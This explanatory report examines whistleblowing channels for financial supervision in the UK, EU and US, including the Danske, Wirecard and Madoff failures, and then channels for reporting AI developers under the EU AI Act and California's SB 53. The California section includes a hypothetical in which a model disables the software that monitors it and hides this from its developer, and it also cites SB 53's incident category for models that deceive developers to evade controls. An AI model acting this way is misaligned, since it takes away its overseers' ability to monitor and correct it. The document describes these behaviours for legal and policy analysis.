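The PRA and the Bank received 271 disclosures in the year to March 2026, according to the Bank of England's *Prescribed Persons (Reports on Disclosures of Information) Regulations 2017* (2026). They treated 257 as protected disclosures under the act. Of the other 14, five were about issues outside their remit at firms they regulated, two were about firms they did not regulate, and seven came from people who were not legally whistleblowers. The whistleblowing team still gave all 14 to supervisors, because information can be useful whatever its legal status.

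The Bank also recorded where the 257 protected disclosures came from:

- 176 came from the FCA;
- 35 came from whistleblowers who had told both bodies;
- 30 went to the PRA first, which passed them to the FCA;
- 16 went to the PRA and no further, because they concerned only its own remit, did not concern financial regulation or contained too little information.

So more than two thirds of the reports reached the PRA through the FCA. The UK scheme seems to work largely because the supervisors sort the reports, not because workers know where to send them. A report sent to the wrong supervisor can still reach the right one, but the PRA then depends on the FCA's staff to recognise a soundness problem in a complaint about conduct.

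By the end of the year, 17 of the 257 disclosures had helped supervisors manage a potential risk. Another 94 had provided intelligence that the Bank could not yet act on but kept for later, 57 were of low value and led to no activity, and 89 were still open. About one in ten of the 168 disclosures with a result had helped manage a risk. In one case, a whistleblower reported that a firm had inflated the profits from its new business and that senior managers were complicit. Supervisors confidentially raised the firm's profit reporting with the firm and its external auditors. The Bank believes this reduced the risk of misstated accounts.

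The FCA's *Prescribed Persons Annual Report 2025/26* (2026) covers many more cases. The FCA received 1,375 new reports, 22% more than the year before, and 68% of the people who sent them gave contact details. It closed 1,252 cases, some of which had arrived in earlier years:

| Result | Closed cases |
|---|---|
| Significant action, such as enforcement or restrictions on a firm | 59 (5%) |
| Action to reduce harm, such as a visit or an information request | 464 (37%) |
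| Informed the FCA's work, with no direct action on the report | 662 (53%) |
| Recorded for future reference | 43 (3%) |
| Other, including duplicates and matters outside its remit | 24 (2%) |

The FCA adds the first two rows together to claim direct action in 42% of cases. This figure isn't directly comparable with the PRA's one in ten, because the FCA includes cases in which it only asked the firm for information, while the PRA counts only disclosures that helped it manage a risk.

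More recent data on serious cases are encouraging. Chmiel (2026) reports in *FCA Takes Significant Action in 56 Whistleblowing Cases, Up Sevenfold* that the FCA took significant action in 56 of the 395 cases it closed between April and June 2026, nearly as many as in the whole of the previous year. The share of cases that led to any direct action barely changed, at 43%. The FCA may have acted more forcefully, or a batch of older, more serious cases may have closed at the same time.

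### One bank, two kinds of wrongdoing

Suppose an employee in a bank's finance department discovers that the bank is overstating its capital, the money of its own that absorbs losses. She also learns that branch staff have been selling risky bonds to pensioners as if they were savings accounts. She puts both in one report because she suspects they have the same cause, a bonus scheme that rewards managers for growth however they achieve it.

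Each part has a different destination:

| | Overstated capital | Mis-sold bonds |
|---|---|---|
| Euro area, significant bank | ECB | National authority for consumer protection |
| Euro area, smaller bank | National supervisor | National authority for consumer protection |
| UK, bank that both bodies regulate | PRA | FCA |

If she works at a significant bank in the euro area and sends everything to the ECB, the capital allegation should reach the team that supervises her bank. The team might begin by checking her claim against documents it already holds, which is the ECB's most common form of follow-up. If the bank has falsified its capital figures, those documents may contain the same false figures, and the allegation could stall unless she attached evidence that the supervisors have never seen.

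The mis-selling allegation is more likely to get lost. The ECB may pass information to another authority where it thinks this appropriate or the law requires it, but it usually invites people who send consumer complaints to resubmit them elsewhere. If she reported anonymously and no longer checks her inbox, she will miss the invitation. She may also go on assuming that the ECB is dealing with the whole matter, because it can't tell her the outcome.

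She might do better to start with her national supervisor. The ECB notes that some national supervisors redirect such complaints themselves, often to another department of the same institution, and they would send the capital allegation on to the ECB. But this varies by country, so she would first have to find out how her own supervisor is organised.

In the UK she could write to either the PRA or the FCA. If she chose the PRA, it would keep the capital allegation and share the report with the FCA, so she would not have to report twice. If she chose the FCA, it would probably share the capital allegation with the PRA, as it did with 176 disclosures last year, but it has not promised to. She could avoid the uncertainty by reporting to both, as 35 people did.

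Even when both halves arrive, each supervisor could reasonably decide that its half isn't worth pursuing. The PRA might find the capital error too small to threaten the bank and keep the report for reference, while the FCA might see a handful of bad sales and note them for its next visit. The bonus scheme that connects them would then continue, because it looks serious only when both problems are considered together. Neither body publishes figures on how often this happens, so the risk is plausible but undocumented. An employee can reduce it by explaining the connection in the report and telling each supervisor that the other has a copy.

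### When the recipient decides the protection

Two US federal acts protect people who report financial wrongdoing, but they differ on whom the employee must tell. An employee who reports a fraud to the wrong recipient can lose time and legal protection.

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The legal scholar Kampourakis explains in *Whistleblowers as regulatory intermediaries* that the act protects an employee who reports conduct they reasonably believe to be securities fraud or fraud against shareholders. The employee may report to a federal regulator or law enforcement agency, a member of Congress, or a supervisor at work. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), a court held that the act does not protect leaks to the press.

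An employee who faces retaliation files a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint with the Department of Labor, where the Occupational Safety and Health Administration investigates it. The employee must go through this process before suing in federal court. The employee must first make a basic case that the employer punished them for reporting, and the employer must then show that it would have taken the same action anyway. Placing this second burden on the employer helps the employee, because the employer has the records and knows its own reasons.

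The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added a second route. It lets a whistleblower sue the employer for retaliation without going through that administrative process, and it offers rewards for information that leads to large penalties. But the act defines a whistleblower as someone who gives the SEC information about a breach of securities law.

Courts disagreed about whether Dodd-Frank protected an employee who had complained only to the company. In *Asadi v. G.E. Energy* (2013), one federal appeals court held that it did not. The court relied on the statute's wording and also reasoned that a broader reading would leave the Sarbanes-Oxley protection with no purpose. Two years later, in *Berman v. Neo@Ogilvy*, another appeals court decided that internal complaints did count.

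In *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that an employee who had not reported a securities violation to the SEC was not a whistleblower under Dodd-Frank and could not use its protection against retaliation. The Court relied on the act's definition of "whistleblower" and on the act's purpose and design.

Suppose an accountant at a listed company finds invented revenue and tells her manager, and the company fires her the next day. She can bring a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint, because that act covers reports to a manager. To use Dodd-Frank as well, she would have had to report to the SEC before the company fired her. A report to a different federal regulator would count under Sarbanes-Oxley but not under Dodd-Frank.

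Kampourakis attributes this arrangement to Congress's main aims, which were to get information to regulators and protect trust in the markets. Protecting employees was a means to those ends. He connects Dodd-Frank's preference for reports to the SEC with the distrust of financial self-regulation after 2008. On this view, it makes sense to give the strongest protection to people who bring a regulator information it can use. The drawback is that a worker who learns of a harm outside the regulator's objectives may have no protection. An AI worker who reports a danger that breaks no law is in the same position.

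The two acts also give employees conflicting incentives. Sarbanes-Oxley encourages internal reporting by requiring the audit committees of listed companies to set up a confidential, anonymous channel for concerns about accounting. Dodd-Frank gives its stronger protection only to people who have reported to the SEC. The ruling may be faithful to the text, but it disadvantages employees who first give the company a chance to fix the problem, as most people who report do. They can protect themselves by writing to the SEC before they speak to a manager, but someone who expects the manager to fix the problem has little reason to think of doing so.

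## What happens when the financial supervisor is at fault or no supervisor has jurisdiction?

An employee can send a report to the right authority and still see no action. The authority may have made the reported mistake itself, may lack the legal power to act, or may misunderstand the evidence. Financial supervisors have failed in all three ways, sometimes in the same case.

### Reports against a supervisor

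The ECB drafted and adopted the European Union's *Regulation 468/2014* (2014), which sets out the procedure for reporting a national supervisor, or the ECB itself, to the ECB.

Those rules work reasonably well when the accused is a national supervisor. Suppose an employee of a small bank believes that the national supervisor knew about the bank's bad loans and let it hide them. If she could complain only to that supervisor, its staff would be judging their own inspection. The ECB didn't carry out the inspection, so it has less reason to defend it. It must ask the accused supervisor to comment on the facts, but it may reveal her identity only with her consent or under a court order. The regulation also lets the ECB respond to a weak supervisor by taking over the supervision of a smaller bank when consistent high standards require it.

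The ECB would still have some conflict of interest in investigating a national supervisor, because the two work closely together. The heads of the national supervisors sit on the ECB's Supervisory Board, which prepares its decisions on banks, and their staff work beside the ECB's in the teams that supervise large banks.

Under the regulation, a report about the ECB's own conduct still goes to the ECB, which has "reasonable discretion" over how to assess every report it receives, including those about itself. According to the ECB's *Breach Reporting / Whistleblowing Mechanism* (2020), its Enforcement and Sanctions Division runs the channel. That division may have had no part in the decision being reported, which is some protection, but it belongs to the same institution. Since the ECB keeps outcomes secret, the reporter can't check whether the division treated the ECB as it would treat a bank.

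The ECB has a separate anonymous platform for reporting breaches of professional duties by its own people, with a way to request protection from retaliation (Popovich, 2020, *European Central Bank Introduces New Whistleblowing Framework*). This helps someone inside the ECB report a colleague, but the report again goes to the ECB.

Less than 1% of the 592 prudential reports in 2025, or five at most, concerned alleged breaches by supervisory authorities, according to the ECB. The ECB does not publish how many of these were about itself or what happened to them. The low number might reflect good supervision, but it might equally reflect how little outsiders see of a supervisor's work, since a bank's staff know what inspectors were told but seldom how they assessed it.

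Someone who distrusts the ECB's answer has several places to go, each with a narrow job:

- The European Ombudsman investigates maladministration by EU institutions. She can criticise and recommend, but cannot order the ECB to change a decision.
- The European Court of Auditors examines how efficiently the ECB manages its supervision. It chooses its own subjects and does not decide individual complaints.
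- The EU's anti-fraud office investigates fraud and serious misconduct by staff, which would not cover an honest but bad judgement about a bank.
- The EU's courts can annul an ECB decision, but a person whom the decision does not directly and individually concern usually cannot bring the case.
- The European Banking Authority (EBA) can investigate whether a supervisor has broken EU law. This includes the ECB in its supervisory role, and since 2020 the EBA has been able to act on well-substantiated information from individuals.

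None of these offers a right to a fresh decision on the original report. The EBA comes closest, because it considers whether the supervisor broke the law, which is what the reporter asked. But the heads of the national supervisors control its main board, and their handling of the Danske Bank case is a reason to doubt that supervisors can judge one another.

### Reports outside the ECB's remit

The ECB's channel excludes consumer protection and money laundering, which the ECB describes as matters exclusively for national authorities or the EBA. In practice, national authorities have mostly handled them, since the EBA does not supervise banks directly. Some countries have a single financial supervisor for everything, while others give consumer complaints or money laundering to a separate body.

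With an exclusion of this kind, another body still has the power to act. The exclusion becomes a jurisdictional gap if that body denies responsibility or has too few staff to use its power.

The ECB's remit also overlaps with that of anti-money-laundering authorities, because a bank that launders money usually has poor internal controls, which the ECB supervises. Of the 2025 prudential reports in which supervisors could establish what kind of breach was alleged, the ECB put 63% under internal governance, the category that includes risk management and controls. An employee of a large bank who sees colleagues accepting suspicious clients without proper checks could therefore report the clients to the national anti-money-laundering authority and the poor controls to the ECB, but she would have to know that the same event counts as two breaches.

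The EU has since created an Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA), which began work in July 2025 and took over the EBA's anti-money-laundering duties at the start of 2026. From 2028 it will directly supervise up to 40 of the riskiest financial firms that operate across borders. National authorities will still supervise the rest, and AMLA will coordinate them. If a national authority is failing, AMLA can ask the European Commission for permission to supervise a particular firm itself.

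AMLA's design addresses a complaint about the EBA. In Vixio's *Estonia And Denmark Regulators Helped Vote Down EBA’s Proposal That They Broke* (2021), Markus Ferber, a member of the European Parliament, said the EBA was "not sufficiently independent from its national overlords". At AMLA, an executive board of independent full-time members, rather than a board of national supervisors, makes decisions about the 40 firms it supervises directly. That should help a worker at one of those firms if the national supervisor has been too lenient. It will make much less difference to a worker at a small bank, and none to someone reporting mis-sold bonds, because consumer protection stays with the existing supervisors.

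### Danske Bank in Estonia

Between 2007 and 2015, around €200 billion of suspicious transactions flowed through the Estonian branch of Danske Bank, Denmark's largest bank. In December 2013, Howard Wilkinson, who ran the branch's trading unit, emailed managers in Copenhagen to warn that the branch was knowingly dealing with criminals. One customer, a British partnership, had filed false accounts in the UK. Wilkinson sent more warnings over the next few months and left the bank in 2014, bound by a confidentiality agreement.

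The bank hired the law firm Bruun & Hjejle to investigate, and the firm reported in 2018 that the bank had neither investigated Wilkinson's allegations properly nor passed them to the board of directors. This finding is more credible because the bank was paying the firm, which gave it some reason to be lenient. The internal channel therefore failed first, and the supervisors did not have Wilkinson's information.

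A country outside the EU had also told both the Danish and the Estonian supervisor of its concerns about money laundering. The Danish supervisor oversaw the bank as a whole, while the Estonian supervisor oversaw much of what the branch did. The Danish supervisor held that the host country, in this case Estonia, was mainly responsible for policing money laundering at a branch. The Estonian supervisor inspected the branch in 2014 and found serious, systematic violations, but by then the money had been flowing for years.

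The chair of the Danish supervisor's board also had a personal conflict of interest. Henrik Ramlau-Hansen, who took the post in 2016, had been Danske's chief financial officer while the suspicious money was passing through Estonia. He resigned in May 2018, when the supervisor published its criticism of the bank. An employee with a document about Danske's finances would have had good reason to hesitate before giving it to the supervisor, although Ramlau-Hansen's earlier job does not prove that he influenced anything.

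In September 2018 the European Commission asked the EBA to examine whether the two supervisors had broken EU law. EBA staff identified four breaches of two banking directives and one money laundering directive. A panel of the EBA's chair and six board members from countries not under investigation then proposed a formal finding. The full Board of Supervisors, on which the head of each national supervisor has a vote, had the final decision.

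The EBA's *Board of Supervisors meeting* (2019), the minutes for 16 and 17 April, records that the board rejected the finding. The Danish and Estonian members defended themselves in presentations and argued that the legal analysis was stretched unreasonably far. Others objected that the EBA was applying current standards to old conduct, or relying too heavily on the warnings from the non-EU country. Many thought the EBA should concentrate on improving supervision instead of investigating past failures. Only one member supported the finding, pointing out that it would lead to recommendations, not punishment.

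At the same meeting the board reappointed Jesper Berg, the head of the Danish supervisor, to the EBA's management board.

For two and a half years the public did not know how each country had voted, because the EBA refused to release the record until the European Ombudsman intervened. The record showed that Denmark and Estonia had voted on their own case, as MLex's *Danske laundering probe saw Danish, Estonian supervisors vote on their own case* (2021) reported. According to Vixio, they and eleven other countries voted against the finding, twelve abstained, and only the Banque de France voted for it.

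Without the two accused supervisors, the result would still have been eleven votes to one, so their participation did not decide the case. It is more troubling that at least five of the six national supervisors on the panel that proposed the finding must have declined to support it in the full board. They may have heard persuasive arguments in between, and some panel members complained that they had been given too little time and too small a part in assessing the defence. But according to the minutes, members also remarked that other supervisors could face similar criticism over banks that had gone wrong, and every member ran an authority that might be criticised in this way.

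The legal objections deserve some weight. In the EBA's *Request to investigate a possible breach of Union law under Article 17* (2019), a letter to the Commission ten days later, the interim chair explained that many members thought the duties in the directives were not "clear and unconditional", so could not support a finding of breach. A number of members accepted that, with hindsight, the two authorities had failed in their supervision. This was far from clearing the authorities, but the Danish FSA presented it that way. In its *Comment EBA investigation*, Berg said his authority had acted in accordance with EU legislation. The Danish FSA (2019) wrote a fortnight after the vote that the board had decided there was no breach.

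The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Banking Authority’s refusal to grant public access*, issued in February 2022, found that the Danish and Estonian members should not have voted. The EBA argued that its founding law did not provide for excluding anyone, and that the Commission had given it the same advice. But the EBA had barred members with "material" conflicts from voting since 2011, and the Ombudsman saw no good reason to treat institutional conflicts differently. She also cited the European Court of Auditors, which had found written evidence of attempts to lobby panel members while they were deliberating.

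New rules from January 2020 bar a member from both the discussion and the vote when the accused authority is the member's own or another from the same country. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest. The rules don't address the interest that all supervisors share in not setting a precedent, which is harder to remove through legislation.

In the Danske case, the bank's own channel failed, the two supervisors acted late and disagreed about whose job it was to act, and a conflict of interest undermined the attempt to hold the supervisors to account. The ECB's platform would not have helped Wilkinson because it did not exist when he wrote, Denmark does not belong to the ECB's supervisory system, and money laundering was outside its remit.

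### Wirecard

Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion in its accounts probably did not exist. Pav Gill, a lawyer in its Singapore office, had investigated suspicious accounting there and left in 2018. He shared documents with the Financial Times, which published its first articles based on them in January 2019.

Germany's financial supervisor, BaFin, had classed Wirecard's parent company as a technology business, so it supervised the group's bank but not the group as a whole. A private body, the Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel, was the first to examine listed companies' accounts, and BaFin could take over only in limited circumstances, such as when it had serious doubts about the panel's work. BaFin asked the panel to examine Wirecard in February 2019, but the panel had few staff and no police powers, and it had not finished when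 the company collapsed. The European Securities and Markets Authority reviewed the affair in November 2020 and found that BaFin and the panel had understood their roles in detecting fraud differently.

BaFin did have jurisdiction over market manipulation, and it acted fast on it. In February 2019 it banned new short positions (bets that the share price would fall) in Wirecard for two months. In April it filed a criminal complaint against two Financial Times journalists and several short sellers on suspicion of colluding to manipulate the price. Prosecutors dropped the case against the journalists in 2020.

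Short sellers sometimes spread false stories, so the suspicion had some basis. But BaFin had acted against the people who described the fraud, while saying it lacked authority over the company that committed it. Another Wirecard employee reading the news that spring would have learned to avoid BaFin.

Wirecard accounted for 2.4% of the private trades that BaFin's staff reported in the first half of 2020, up from 1.7% the year before. In January 2021 BaFin reported one employee to prosecutors on suspicion of insider dealing, for selling a Wirecard-linked product the day before the company disclosed that money was missing. The European review criticised BaFin's controls on its employees' shareholdings and warned that BaFin's frequent and detailed reporting to the finance ministry raised a risk of political influence. No inquiry has shown that an employee's shares changed a supervisory decision,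 but a whistleblower could not rule that out, and this doubt harmed BaFin as a reporting channel.

The main failure at Wirecard was jurisdictional, because no public body with real investigative power thought it was responsible for checking the parent company's accounts. Conflicts of interest made this worse. BaFin also lacked competence, or at least curiosity, since it could have tested the newspaper's claims before treating the journalists as suspects.

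### Madoff and the SEC

Bernard Madoff ran the largest known Ponzi scheme, paying old investors with new investors' money, until he confessed in December 2008. Harry Markopolos, an analyst at a rival firm in Boston, had been warning the SEC since 2000. His employer had asked him to design a product that matched Madoff's returns, and he concluded that the returns were mathematically impossible. His 2005 memorandum, "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud," listed about thirty warning signs.

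The SEC's inspector general investigated how the agency had missed Madoff's fraud and reported in August 2009. The SEC had received six substantive complaints about Madoff since 1992 and had carried out three examinations and two investigations. It did not take the basic step in any of them of asking an independent third party whether his trades had happened.

In 2000 an official in the SEC's Boston office told Markopolos that he had forwarded Markopolos's complaint to the New York office, where Madoff was based, but the inspector general found no evidence that he had. Markopolos tried again in 2001. This time the Boston office did forward the complaint, but the New York office decided within a day not to investigate. Later, examiners from Washington and New York were looking into Madoff at the same time and didn't know about each other until Madoff mentioned it.

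The New York enforcement staff who received the 2005 memorandum gave most of the work to a recently graduated lawyer with little experience of such cases. They discounted Markopolos partly because he neither worked for Madoff nor invested with him. When they questioned Madoff in 2006, he gave them the number of the account at the clearing house where his clients' shares were supposed to be, but nobody followed it up. He later told the inspector general that he had expected one phone call to expose him.

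The SEC failed in the Madoff case through incompetence. This independent body received a correct, detailed report several times and could not tell that it was correct. A conflict of interest was an obvious suspicion, because Madoff was prominent in the industry and a former SEC official had married his niece, but the inspector general found no evidence that any improper connection had influenced the examinations or investigations. Jurisdiction wasn't the problem either, since the SEC had ample power to demand Madoff's records.

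### What the EU's whistleblower law could have changed

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) sets minimum standards for protecting people who report breaches of EU law in areas including financial services, money laundering and consumer protection. Member states had until 17 December 2021 to put it into national law, so it came too late for Danske and Wirecard, and it would not have applied to the SEC. Applying its rules to these cases still shows how they could help.

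The Directive requires each country to give its authorities "independent and autonomous" channels for external reports. A channel qualifies if it keeps information complete and confidential from unauthorised staff, and stores reports durably enough for later investigation. A supervisor can meet both criteria while investigating itself. The Directive also requires companies to appoint an "impartial" person or department to follow up internal reports, but it does not use that word for the authorities.

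Secure channels could have helped Wilkinson considerably in 2013 by giving him a safer way to reach the Estonian or Danish supervisor, but they would not have kept a former Danske executive from chairing the Danish supervisor. At BaFin, better separation of the reporting channel might have reassured an employee worried about staff who owned Wirecard shares, if the few people with access to the reports owned none. Markopolos had no trouble getting his reports to the SEC.

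An authority that receives a report it has no power to address must send it securely, within a reasonable time, to the authority that has that power, and must tell the reporter without delay. If Wilkinson had written to Copenhagen and the Danish supervisor considered the matter Estonian, this rule could have forced it to say so and send the report on. The text doesn't say whether the duty crosses borders. If it does, two supervisors who each thought the other responsible would at least have had to say so in writing to someone who could object.

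A duty to forward reports would have helped less in the Wirecard case, because forwarding only works if another body can act on the report, and the duty can't create jurisdiction. BaFin could have sent a report about the parent company's accounts to the private panel, but the panel already had the case and lacked the means to solve it. The duty also wouldn't have applied to the Madoff case, which moved between two offices of one agency.

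The deadlines for feedback would have helped Markopolos more. Under the Directive, an authority must acknowledge a report within seven days unless that would endanger the reporter or the reporter asks it not to. It must also explain, within three months or six in justified cases, what it is doing and why. If the SEC had been bound by these rules in 2000, its Boston office would have had to tell Markopolos that summer what it was doing with his complaint, and he could have sent it to the New York office himself. But a deadline guarantees only a reply, and in 2006 a truthful reply would have been that investigators had questioned Madoff and found no fraud.

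Companies also have three months to reply to a report. Danske would have owed Wilkinson a reply by about early April 2014, around the time he left. If none had come, he would have known to report outside the bank, and his confidentiality agreement could not have stopped him, because the Directive doesn't allow any contract to waive the rights it grants.

These deadlines bind national authorities but not the ECB, because the Directive defines a "competent authority" as a national one. The Directive still protects people who report to EU bodies from retaliation. Someone who reports a small bank to a national supervisor therefore has a right to feedback, while someone who reports a large bank to the ECB, or reports the ECB itself, has the same protection from retaliation by an employer but may never hear what happened.

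The Directive allows workers to disclose a breach publicly when an authority is compromised. A worker who goes to the press keeps the law's protection if an authority took no appropriate action within the time limit. A worker may also go straight to the press if they have reasonable grounds to believe that there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, that reporting to an authority would bring retaliation, or that the authority is unlikely to deal with the breach, for example because it "may be in collusion with the perpetrator" or involved in the breach.

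This could have helped Wilkinson only partly. Reporting inside the bank would not have been enough, so he would have had to try a supervisor first or show grounds for distrusting both supervisors. In 2014 he could not have known what EBA staff would conclude about them in 2019.

In the Wirecard case, Gill gave his documents to the Financial Times before BaFin acted against its journalists, so he could not have cited that action as evidence that BaFin would ignore him. A colleague who came forward after April 2019 would have had a strong argument that BaFin was unlikely to act effectively. That argument would not have required proof that BaFin colluded with Wirecard, which nobody has shown. The rule protects workers who disclose, not reporters, so BaFin could still have filed its complaint against the journalists who published.

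Public disclosure works by embarrassing an authority into looking again or by warning people who can protect themselves. In May 2001 the trade publication MARHedge and the financial weekly Barron's both printed doubts about Madoff's returns. Some investors kept their money away from him, but the SEC did not open an examination in response to the articles. It looked at Madoff again several times and still did not check whether he had made the trades.

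## Which public bodies accept reports about AI developers today?

The European Commission's AI Office and the attorneys general of California and New York now have a stated role in receiving reports from AI workers. Several other bodies will accept a report, although AI models are not their main business. The tester in LawAI's bioweapon example could write to almost any of these bodies, but most of them could do little unless the release had also broken a law they enforce.

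### The European AI Office

The AI Office enforces the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, against providers of general-purpose models. These models can do many kinds of task and include the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. The office opened a channel for insiders on 24 November 2025, according to A&O Shearman's *EU AI Office Launches Whistleblower Tool To Report AI Act Breaches* (2025). AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) welcomed the channel as the world's first to specialise in AI. AIWI discloses that it had advised on the channel's policies, so it was partly reviewing its own work.

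Anyone with a professional connection to a provider can use the European Commission's AI Act whistleblower tool. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies. The Commission's guidance, quoted in *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (Creatives Unite, 2025), adds former employees.

Blueprint for Free Speech's *EU launches world's first whistleblower mailbox for AI* points out that people who work outside the EU, such as a tester in San Francisco, can also report to the EU AI Office, because it is responsible for AI products available in the EU. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, but only if their working relationship comes under EU law. The San Francisco tester would probably have to rely on the office to keep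 their name secret.

The Commission invites reports of breaches of the Act and of "any other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust". A worker therefore doesn't have to work out which article of the Act applies before reporting, although the office can enforce only the Act.

In the bioweapon example, the Act may well apply. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains that providers of the most advanced models must assess and mitigate "systemic risks". The Commission counts chemical and biological incidents, loss of control and cyber offence among these risks, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). A company that released the model without dealing with its test results could therefore have broken EU law, even if the same release was lawful in California,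 and the tester would be reporting a possible breach as well as a danger.

In their guide to the Directive, published on a Future of Life Institute website, Koivula and Koch were unsure whether reports of risks arising solely from a company's internal use of a model would qualify for protection. This matters because a company may use its most capable model internally for months before releasing it.

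### Anonymity and replies from Brussels

Like the ECB's platform, the channel gives anonymous reporters a secure inbox, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. AIWI reports that three dedicated staff members receive all reports and need the reporter's consent to share identifying information with third parties, but says it cannot verify how well these protections work in practice.

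The AI Office promises more feedback than the ECB does. According to Pingen, the office confirms receipt within seven working days, says within fourteen whether it is competent to handle the case, and reports on its follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional circumstances. The second deadline is particularly useful to workers who have picked the wrong authority, because they learn of the mistake within weeks. The Directive's deadlines don't bind EU bodies, so the office made these commitments voluntarily and could presumably loosen them without a change in the law.

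According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the AI Office supervises general-purpose models, AI systems whose maker also built the underlying model, and systems inside very large online platforms and search engines, while national authorities enforce the rules for other systems. ChatGPT falls under the AI Office because OpenAI makes both the chatbot and the model. If a small company built a recruitment tool on the same model, a complaint about the tool would normally go to a national authority, while a complaint about the model would still go to the AI Office. AIWI says the office will refer reports outside its remit to the appropriate national channel.

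National governments were slow to set up channels for reports about AI. Koivula and Koch noted in 2025 that Ireland, where several American developers have their European headquarters, had not yet designated a body to receive them. They still expected workers to get the strongest protection by reporting to a national authority, but they wrote this before the AI Office opened its own channel.

The European Commission runs two more reporting channels, neither of them anonymous. Anyone can use the first, but it excludes complaints about the duties of general-purpose model providers, according to the Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*. Companies that build products on someone else's model can complain about those duties through the second, which Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes as narrower and more technical.

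These rules leave out some outsiders. An academic with no professional connection to a developer might find that its public model gives dangerous biological help. She can't use the insiders' channel, and she can't file a formal complaint about the model provider's duties because she doesn't build products on the model. She can still write to the AI Office, but without the secure inbox or the promised timetable.

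### What the AI Office can compel

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to force model providers to cooperate. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes powers that escalate in three steps:

- The office can demand technical documents, summaries of training data and other evidence of compliance.
- If that information isn't enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through a programming interface or to the source code.
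- If it finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can require the provider to comply, to reduce the risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model.

The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, these powers apply to companies outside the EU, and the Commission can fine a company just for refusing an information request. AP reports that the Commission also reserves the right to interview a company's staff during an investigation.

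An insider can make these powers much more effective. If the office asks a company for its evidence on biological risk, the company's lawyers choose what to send. But if a worker has told the office the name and date of a particular test, the office can ask for that test and can tell when the company's answer leaves it out. The company risks a fine for giving incomplete or misleading information.

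A report is unlikely to lead straight to a fine. The Commission calls technical compliance dialogues with providers its "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for when dialogue isn't enough. If a provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter, Christoph explains. This could fix a dangerous release faster than years of litigation would. It also lets the company present its side in private to officials who may have only an anonymous worker's documents to weigh against it.

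The office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, but Mätzler, who represents model providers, gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He says the providers received documents headed "Simple request for information". One set of requests covered safety, security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of released models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

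By November the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their recent safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. None of these accounts connects a request to a worker's report, but an insider could answer the Commission's questions or check the company's answers.

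Uuk also summarises an open letter by campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament, who complain that the Act's most demanding obligations depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, which would require more people than the office's small staff. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the evaluation unit at 36 staff. AP reported days later that the Commission was adding 38 people to the office, and the two figures may describe largely the same team.

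### California's two offices

Under California's SB 53, covered employees can report a catastrophic risk to the attorney general. Companies send their incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to disasters.

A developer must tell the Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Four kinds of event count:

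- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this causes injury, death or property loss;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes injury or death;
- outside a test designed to provoke it, a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

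In the first three cases, harm must already have happened. Large developers also send the Office of Emergency Services quarterly summaries of their risk assessments, but the Institute for Law & AI points out that they don't have to report a specific danger that hasn't yet caused an incident. The office therefore mostly learns about incidents after they happen, but a worker can warn the attorney general about a danger beforehand.

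SB 53 also lets members of the public report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services. A worker could use that route after an incident, but the act does not name the office as a recipient of covered employees' warnings about catastrophic risk.

California's attorney general already runs a telephone hotline for whistleblowers in every industry. State law keeps the caller's identity and the employer's name confidential during the initial review, and directs the attorney general to refer calls to the appropriate authority. A labour agency can take up a complaint about unpaid wages, but it is less clear who would take up a complaint about a bioweapon test. In November 2025 AIWI expected the attorney general to introduce a new channel for reports under SB 53. Blueprint for Free Speech thought external channels should be comprehensive, accessible, anonymous and staffed by people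 who understand the technology, and doubted that the act met this standard.

SB 53 sets no deadline for the attorney general to reply to a worker, but it requires a large developer to give monthly updates to any covered employee who uses its internal channel.

### Where California's powers run out

Mondaq's *Where AI Regulation Stands Today Part 2* explains that state attorneys general, including California's, can demand documents and compel testimony before filing a lawsuit. California's attorney general can therefore often investigate, but the Institute for Law & AI concludes that he has no clear mandate to intervene unless someone has broken a law. It also concludes that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour.

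For example, an engineer might discover that a model in everyday use has been disabling the software that monitors it and hiding this from its developer. She believes this has materially increased a catastrophic risk. If the company still hasn't told the Office of Emergency Services three weeks later, it has missed the 15-day deadline. The engineer can report this to the attorney general, who can ask that office whether it received a report and, if it didn't, go to court for a penalty. Any employee can make this kind of report, because it concerns a breach of the law.

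In the second case, the bioweapon example, nothing has happened yet, so the company has no incident to report and has missed no deadline. Even if the attorney general believes the tester's account, he may have nothing to enforce. He could ask the company to delay, and his request would carry some weight, but the company could refuse.

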